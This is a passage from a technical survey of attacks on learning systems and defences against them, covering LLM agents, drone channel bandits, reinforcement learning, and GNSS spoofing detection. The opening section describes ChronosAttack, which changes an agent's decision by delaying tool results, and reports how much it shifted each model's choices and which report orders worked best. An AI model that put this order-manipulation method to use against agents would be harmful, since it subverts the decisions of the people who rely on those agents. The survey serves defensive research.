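Agents built on language models often call several tools at once, such as searches or database queries. Some agents read each result as it arrives, so they read the slowest tool's result last. In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) tested whether an attacker could change an agent's decision by delaying these results without altering them.

The researchers invented six decisions: choosing a cloud backup, a shipping partner, a software release, a microgrid plan, a tree-planting programme and a water supply. Each had three options and no correct answer, and the researchers chose the attacker's preferred option in advance. In the main test, they gave the agent one report at a time, asked for a provisional choice after each, and told it not to treat the order of arrival as a sign of importance.

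In the tree-planting task, four reports covered equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost. The equity report favoured the attacker's option. Qwen3-235B chose that option in 0 of 30 trials when the equity report came first and in 30 of 30 when it came last. With the simulated response times, delaying the report by only 151 milliseconds was enough to make it come last.

Other models reacted differently. The table shows how often each chose the attacker's option in the four newer tasks, in the natural order and in an attack order chosen without testing any model.

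| Model | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% → 93% | 80% → 90% | 3% → 3% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 47% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% → 90% | 13% → 67% | 93% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

Eight of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant shift toward the attacker's option. In three of the others, the model already chose that option every time, so the attack could not increase the rate. The attack order backfired with Gemini in the earlier cloud-backup test, which also included GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It reduced how often Gemini chose the attacker's option from 100% to 7%.

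An attacker who can test different orders does better. Moafi and Vashagh ran all 24 orders of the tree-planting reports ten times on each model, then tried the most effective order in new trials. It raised how often GPT-5.6 Terra chose the target from 0% to 60%, although the untested order had no effect on that model. The rate rose from 37% to 100% for Gemini and from 0% to 97% for Qwen3. They found no stronger order for Claude, which usually chose the target anyway.

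#### Four ways to remove the attacker's order

All four defences stop the attacker from choosing the order in which the model reads the reports. The defences can still change the decision themselves, because the model has to read the evidence in some form. Using examples from the tree-planting task, the table compares how often a model chose the attacker's option under each defence with how often it did so in the natural order without a defence.

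| Defence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Waits for every report and presents them together in a fixed order | Gemini: 60%, compared with 37% |
| Random order | Shuffles the reports for each decision | Qwen3: 40%, compared with 0% |
| Vote | Asks for a decision under all 24 orders and abstains unless one option gets 16 votes | Qwen3: 70%, compared with 0% |
| Order-invariant synthesis | Summarises each report separately, then decides from the summaries in a fixed order | GPT-5.6 Terra: 3%, compared with 0% |

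The vote failed for Qwen3 because many of the 24 orders led it to the attacker's option. Synthesis kept the other three models at or below their natural rates. It needed five or six model calls per decision, about the same as an undefended agent and far fewer than the vote's 24. But even without an attack, it shifted about 30% of Gemini's choices from one option to another overall. Since the tasks had no correct answers, the tests cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

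Moafi and Vashagh gave the models stored reports in a set order rather than delaying live tools, so the results do not show that an attacker could produce the necessary delays in a working system. Unlike the other learners in this report, the agents did not learn across rounds. They revised a decision within one session, and each trial began with a new chat.

#### Timing also changes what an agent looks up

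Within a session, an early result can still have lasting effects if it determines what the agent searches for next. Ren, Zhang and colleagues studied this without an attacker in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever* (2026). In one example, an agent had to compare the death dates of film directors with only one search. When a document naming one director arrived early, the agent looked up his biography and answered correctly. When the name arrived late, the agent used its search to identify him and never found the date.

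In the main experiments, agents received the same six documents in different orders and could search after reading two. The order changed which documents they retrieved, with disagreement 11.6 to 23.8 percentage points higher between orders than between repeated runs of the same order. Sorting the first two documents did not help, because different orders still began with different documents. After all six had arrived, disagreement in the agents' next proposed searches was still 5.5 to 14.7 points higher between orders than between repeated runs.

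Ren and colleagues reduced this effect by splitting each question into parts. The agent works on a part only when all the evidence for it has arrived, and a fixed rule decides which part gets the next search. Disagreement between orders was then within one percentage point of disagreement between repeated runs. When several parts needed the same search, replacing the fixed rule with one that gave the search to whichever part was ready first added 21.6 points of disagreement, even though the proposed searches hardly changed.

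## Which defences work, and what happens when attacks are combined?

A defence often changes an attack into a less harmful one instead of stopping it. If the drone rejects a forged report, for example, it still lacks the true one, so the spoofing has the same effect as jamming. When an attacker combines false feedback with delay, the harms from the two can add instead of multiplying if the attacker can hold back only a limited number of reports at once.

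### What each defence turns an attack into

The table covers four protections for the drone's link to the ground station. Its entries are inferred from the models of jamming, spoofing and delay rather than from tests.

| Defence | Attack | What the attack becomes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on every report | Forged or altered report | Missing report | A compromised ground station can sign false reports |
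| Signed slot number | Report credited to the wrong slot | Ordinary delay | The attacker can choose which reports to delay |
| Time limit | Very late report | Missing report | The attacker can hold successes and pass on failures |
| Encryption | Blocking only the successes | Blocking without regard to the result | The attacker can still choose the channel and the moment |

Without any of these defences, about 41 forged failures are enough to drive UCB1 off the drone's best channel. The ground station can sign a report for every slot, including the failures, and the drone can skip the update when no valid report arrives. An attacker who can read the reports then has to block about 204 successes to get the same result. If the station also encrypts the results, the attacker cannot tell which reports are successes, and blocking reports does much less harm.

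Signatures don't protect against an attacker who jams the packets themselves. The ground station then correctly reports the failures, which can still make UCB1 switch away from its best channel.

A slot number protects the drone only if the signature covers it, since an attacker could otherwise swap the numbers between reports. If reports have no slot numbers, delaying each one by one slot can reverse the ranking of two channels. With signed slot numbers, the same delay adds at most 1.4 packets to UCB1's regret bound.

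Channel labels help less when an attacker changes the drone's action. Suppose the drone chooses the first channel but its radio transmits on the fourth. The ground station can record the channel only for packets that arrive. If the drone relies on these partial labels, it attributes the successes to the fourth channel and the failures to the first. This is worse than having no channel labels, so the drone also needs a reliable record of what its own radio did.

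With a time limit of 100 slots, the drone never waits for more than about 100 reports at once, and giving up on a report does no more harm than losing one observation. But an attacker who holds back only the successes gains as much as one who blocks them. The drone therefore also needs encryption, or it must allow for the possibility that every missing report was a success.

The drone can easily stop replay on this link by rejecting any slot number it has already seen. Replay is harder to stop in satellite navigation. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) note in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* that attackers can relay or replay authenticated signals, and can delay each satellite's signal separately to control the false position. The signatures remain valid because the attacker changes only the timing. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond,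 so even a tiny delay can shift the calculated position a long way.

### Checking a few rewards against a trusted source

An independent check can reveal that the sender is lying, which a signature cannot do. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that can spend resources to see the true reward in any round it chooses, through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker can falsify every unverified reward.

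A number of checks that grows with ln T is provably enough to restore logarithmic regret, however much the attacker falsifies. No algorithm can restore it if the number of checks grows more slowly than ln T.

A rough calculation for the drone shows how much verification this might take. Suppose it knows that the best channel leads by at least 0.2. It verifies the same number of reports from each channel, settles on the best one and ignores all unverified reports.

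| Horizon | Checks per channel | Total checks | Share of slots | Packets lost while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 slots | 230 | 1,150 | 11.5% | 322 |
| 1,000,000 slots | 345 | 1,725 | 0.17% | 483 |

The chance of settling on the wrong channel is about one in 10,000 in the shorter run and one in a million in the longer one. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of checks, so verification would take up a large share of a short run.

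In practice, a learner does not know the gap between the arms' mean rewards. The paper's simplest algorithm explores with verified rewards and then commits to an arm, but it may still be exploring when the run ends. The paper's second algorithm, Secure-UCB, avoids this problem and also needs to verify only about ln T rewards over T rounds.

The guarantee is weaker if the learner has a fixed budget of B checks. With B checks, the learner cannot reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√B, and missing a gap of that size adds about T/√B to its regret over the run. Rangi and colleagues' third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, has regret of the order of C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. Over a million slots with 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks improve the guarantee only if the attacker falsifies more than about 10,000 units of feedback. This result applies only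 to weak attackers, and it is an open question whether a fixed budget can help in the same way against strong ones.

The paper also shows that attacks on UCB cannot succeed with much less falsification than the known attacks, which need a logarithmic amount. In a long enough run of T slots, a version of UCB with twice UCB1's exploration bonus plays every arm at least ln(T/2) times, whatever rewards it receives. With five channels and a million slots, that is at least 13 plays of each channel, so the attacker has to keep falsifying rewards.

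### The limits of detecting a man in the middle

Checking every message may be impossible, so a learner may have to infer an attack from the pattern of its observations. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies an attacker that first listens to a system and builds a model of how it moves from state to state. The attacker then takes control of the machinery and shows the learner a simulated sequence of states. The learner has no model of the system, only a Q-function, the set of estimates that Q-learning produces.

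The detector uses a consistency condition that the correct Q-function satisfies. The value of an action should equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The procedure is as follows:

1. After each step, the learner subtracts the reward and the discounted value of the next state from the value it had estimated for its action.
2. It averages these differences separately for each combination of state and action, and ignores combinations it has seen too rarely.
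3. It raises an alarm if any average is larger than (1 + γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor and ε is an upper limit on the error in its Q-function.

Without an attack, no average should exceed (1 + γ)ε in the long run. Under attack, each average should be at least Φ − (1 + γ)ε. Here Φ is the smallest shift, over all combinations of state and action, that the attacker's modelling errors cause in the expected value. The detector can guarantee detection without false alarms only if these ranges do not overlap, which requires

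Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition, because it requires the learner's error to be small compared with the attacker's. For example, if γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, Φ must exceed 0.38. If the attacker models even one combination perfectly, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, although the detector might still flag errors elsewhere.

The condition is harder to meet if the attacker interferes only part of the time. An attack during 10% of steps shifts the averages a tenth as much as a constant attack, so the learner's error has to be ten times smaller. If that error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, as it typically does, the learner needs about 100 times as much data.

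To detect an attacker, the learner must train for a time proportional to how long the attacker has spent listening. No detector can improve on this linear growth, but the constant of proportionality can be large. It includes the factor (1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³, where γ is higher for learners that plan further ahead. This factor is about 9 when γ is 0.4 and about 3,600 when γ is 0.9, so the second learner may need hundreds of times as much training to detect the same attacker.

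The researchers tested the detector on a random walk with 11 states and γ set to 0.4. With 5,000 training steps for the learner and 1,000 for the attacker, the detector caught the attack in the example shown. They then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as the theory predicts.

These guarantees are hard to apply to an online learner. They assume that the learner trained on true data, can bound its error and can watch for as long as necessary. If it keeps updating its Q-function during the attack, its estimates will start to fit the attacker's simulation and the differences will shrink. To detect the attack, it would need to keep an older copy of its estimates. Even then, an alarm could come too late for a system that an attacker can crash within seconds.

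### Detecting false satellite signals

Satellite-spoofing detectors have more information to use, because they can compare the reported position with data from other sensors. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) compare the distance between successive satellite positions with the distance implied by a car's speed and heading. A neural network then tracks the size of the mismatch and how it changes. They tested the method on AV-GPS, a dataset of real driving that includes spoofing.

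Liu and Papadimitratos designed a detector for ordinary phones that compares satellite positions with positions from Wi-Fi and mobile networks. One version also uses the phone's motion sensors. *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) deals with the clocks of mobile networks, which also rely on satellite signals.

| Detector | Test | Spoofing detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabir and colleagues | Main AV-GPS dataset | 95.7% | 0.9% |
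| Sabir and colleagues | New location, partly under trees | 99.9% | 12.6% |
| Sabir and colleagues | One drive with two attacks | 97.3% | 3.2% |
| Liu and Papadimitratos, network positions only | Six drives with simulated attacks | 81–96% | 5–15% |
| Liu and Papadimitratos, network positions only | Phones under real attack | 36–54% | 5–15% |
| *GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* | Clock drifts of at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second | Over 95% | 0.8–0.9% |

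Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when spoofing is rare. Suppose a spoofer falsifies the drone's position in 100 of its 10,000 slots. With the error rates from the main AV-GPS dataset, the detector would raise about 96 correct alarms and 85 false ones. With the rates from the new location, it would raise about 100 correct alarms and 1,250 false ones. If the drone ignored its position after every alarm, it would then lose its context in more than a tenth of its slots because of false alarms alone.

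Most of these false alarms came from the choice of threshold. At the new location, the detector still gave nearly all the spoofed data higher scores than the normal data, so a higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms. But the drone would need data from the new location to choose that threshold. Two standard neural networks, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer, had a lower false alarm rate there, about 9%.

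More complex detectors do not always do better. In a case study, *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) compared a neural detector with one based on a Kalman filter. Both caught the two attacks tested, but the Kalman filter detector detected them sooner on average and had no false-alarm episodes.

Liu and Papadimitratos collected their real attack data at Jammertest 2024, an organised series of attacks in the Norwegian village of Bleik. The detection rate was lower there partly because the village had few Wi-Fi and mobile transmitters, which made the network positions sparse and inaccurate, and not only because the attacks were real. Motion sensors improved detection by up to 32% in that test, but only by up to 7% in the simulated one. There has also been little data for comparing such detectors. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026)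 reports that no suitable smartphone dataset was public before its own.

Slow attacks remain difficult to detect. The network-clock detector misses most drifts of 0.1 nanoseconds per second, because they add up to only 30 nanoseconds in its five-minute window. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) does not cover slow drifts. Its detector uses a model to describe what a car is doing, such as turning right, from camera images and sensor readings. It then compares that description with the movement the satellite positions imply. The researchers drove a car in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and added simulated attacks to the recordings. The detector caught every false turn and every false movement of a stationary car. It was 88–93% accurate when the reported position froze while the car kept moving.

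A distant transmitter can also be harder to detect. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes detecting spoofing from small differences between the signals that reach different drones in a swarm. In its simulations, doubling the distance to the transmitter cut the evidence to a quarter. A 300-metre swarm gave about 123 times as much evidence as a 90-metre one, so the method works best for large swarms and nearby attackers.

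#### How far has signal authentication come?

Authentication would stop many of these attacks before a detector had to identify them. Aldeen and colleagues report that Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, is operational, and that GPS has a protocol called CHIMERA. But most autonomous vehicles in use have older receivers that cannot process either. Drones and cars therefore need other checks, and will still need them once their receivers are upgraded, because authentication does not stop relayed signals.

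### Do the costs of delay and false feedback add or multiply?

Delay can multiply the effect that false feedback has at any given moment. Suppose the drone has used its first channel 1,000 times, with 800 successes, and an attacker has changed 30 of these to failures. The channel's average falls from 0.8 to 0.77. If the attacker also holds back 900 typical reports, so that only 100 have arrived, the same 30 changes lower the average to 0.5.

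This extra influence does not last if the attacker can hold only a limited number of reports. Suppose the limit is P, and the attacker chooses which reports to hold without regard to their content. Once the drone has used a channel 2P times, at least half of that channel's reports have arrived, so the delay at most doubles the effect of the false reports. Over the whole run, the drone therefore suffers the loss from about 2P early uses of each channel, plus at most about twice the loss that false feedback would cause without delays. If P is 100, the drone loses at most 280 packets through early uses of the four inferior channels.

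The harm from false reports and the harm from held reports still add if the attacker chooses which reports to hold. Withholding P successes from n reports lowers their average by at most P/n, which is no more than P false failures would lower it. A learner could therefore allow for C + P false reports. This allowance is useless if the attacker can hold reports without limit.

#### An algorithm for both attacks

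*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) proves an additive bound for a more complex learner. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options and observes only which one the user prefers. In this setting, some information can also appear after the choice, such as how long a meal took to arrive. The algorithm, RCDP-UCB, predicts it from what the learner knows beforehand.

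A standard analysis of this problem produces a term proportional to the corruption budget times the penalty from delay. RCDP-UCB, like earlier defences against false rewards, gives less weight to comparisons of unfamiliar options. If it measured familiarity only by the results that had arrived, an attacker could influence the weights by delaying results. The compared options are known immediately, so RCDP-UCB instead counts every comparison it has made, including those whose results are still missing. The weights therefore do not depend on when results arrive, and the proof can treat false results and missing results as separate errors.

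Regret is of order d(√T + C + M), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of values describing each option. M is the average delay if delays are random, and √D if an attacker sets them within a total delay D. The √D makes sense because an attacker needs a total delay of about m²/2 to hold m results at once, and so can never hold more than about √(2D). With d = 10, T = 1,000,000, C = 100 and D = 1,000,000, the bound is about 21,000 before constants and logarithms. The bound adds C and √D, whose product alone would be 100,000.

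The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The designer knows the combined size of C and M, though not whether the delays are random or chosen by an attacker.
- An attacker who sets the delays can react to results that have already arrived, but not to the result being delayed.
- The value of an option is a weighted sum of its d numbers, and user preferences respond clearly enough to differences in value.
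- The learner sees the later information without delay and can learn to predict it quickly.

Oh also derives a lower bound for the case without later information, and it nearly matches this bound. When an attacker sets the delays, the delay terms in the two bounds differ by a factor of √d. Some additive penalty is therefore unavoidable.

In the tests, the attacker could falsify 25 results. It delivered these immediately and delayed only true results, which gave the false ones the most influence. The delays either totalled 10,000 rounds or were random with an average of 100 rounds. Averaged over ten runs, RCDP-UCB had the lowest regret when all the learners could use the later information. It was given the correct budgets, so the tests do not show what happens when the designer guesses them wrong.

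#### Rewards that can change

The effects of delay and corruption can also be additive when the true rewards follow an arbitrary sequence. *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (Bar-On and Mansour, 2024) treats delay and corruption as versions of the same problem. In its model, the learner may receive a new estimate of every past reward in each round. A late reward is an estimate that is wrong at first and later becomes correct, while a corrupted reward is one that stays wrong.

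Without a time limit, a permanent error counts again in every later round. A false reward in the first of 10,000 slots would add as much to this measure as a report 10,000 slots late. Bar-On and Mansour therefore stop updating each reward after a fixed number of rounds. Any error that remains after that adds at most twice its size to the regret. Ignoring logarithms, the combined bound is of order √(KT + D) + C, where D now counts only delays within the limit.

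For a run of one million slots on five channels, the theorem allows delays of at most five slots. Covering delays of 100 slots would require a run of about 128 billion slots. The result shows that the losses can add, but it gives the drone little practical protection. It also assumes that the attacker plans everything in advance.

### When the truth arrives later

False information does less damage if the learner eventually finds out the truth. In *Robust Online Learning against Malicious Manipulation and Feedback Delay*, Li, Liang and Tizghadam study a classifier that decides how much priority to give network traffic. Some senders disguise their traffic to get a higher priority, but the classifier later receives the true class of each item, so it can learn which disguises senders use.

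In tests on real traffic data, half the senders were malicious and knew the classifier's current settings. When labels arrived ten rounds late, the basic algorithm was 91% accurate, and a version that also used the senders' cost of disguising their traffic was 93% accurate. When the delay varied randomly from 0 to 20 rounds, the figures were 88% and 93%.

*Robust Decentralized Online Learning against Targeted and Untargeted Malicious Data Feature Manipulation* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several classifiers that work together. It gives separate algorithms for senders who know only old settings, senders who know the latest ones, and senders who simply want to cause errors. All three have sublinear regret. As in the earlier work, the guarantees assume that the late labels are true, so they do not cover an attacker who also forges the labels.

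Accurate feedback that arrives late is less useful when the situation keeps changing. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a defender who faces new rewards in each round. The defender sees a falsified version of the rewards, chooses a policy and then learns only how well that policy actually performed. A drone would be in a similar position if it received a forecast of channel quality before each flight and a trusted count of delivered packets afterward.

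The defender knows how the attacker falsifies rewards, but not how strongly. It guesses the strength, computes a policy that would do well if the guess were right, and uses Exp3 to learn which guess works best. Its regret against the best fixed guess grows as √T. Even the best guess may do worse than knowing the true rewards, and the regret does not measure that difference.

The test used a small navigation problem with 512 possible policies and 20 possible guesses. Exp3's bound is about seven times lower with 20 choices than with 512. A defender who learned which guess to make improved much faster than one who ignored the falsified rewards and learned only from the final scores. A defender who always made the same guess kept losing at a steady rate.

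Nika and colleagues also prove that a defender who ignores the falsified rewards can have linear regret, because these rewards still contain information about the current round that old scores cannot replace. A defender who does not know the attacker's method can also have linear regret if the attacker switches between methods. Late feedback from a trusted source therefore does not always prevent linear regret.

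Regret can be much lower if the true rewards come from a fixed distribution and the defender later sees every reward and the attacker's strategy, though a real attacker would be unlikely to reveal that strategy. Under these conditions, regret grows only with ln T against an attacker who always uses the same strength, and roughly as T^¼ or T^⅓ against two kinds of learning attacker.

### Attacks that disable a defence

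None of these bounds covers an attacker who uses one kind of interference to defeat the protection against another. For example, a spoofer who falsifies the drone's clock can make genuine reports fail a time limit, even if their signatures are valid. The drone could avoid this by counting slots itself.

Jamming can also make spoofing easier. Liu and Papadimitratos describe attackers who jam a receiver until it loses the real satellite signals, then send it false ones. A receiver that accepts the first plausible signal after an interruption is easier to spoof than one that checks its new position against its last reliable one.

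Verification has a similar weakness if an attacker can jam the trusted channel. If the drone then relies on unverified reports, the attacker can forge them. If it ignores them, it can't learn until the jamming stops.
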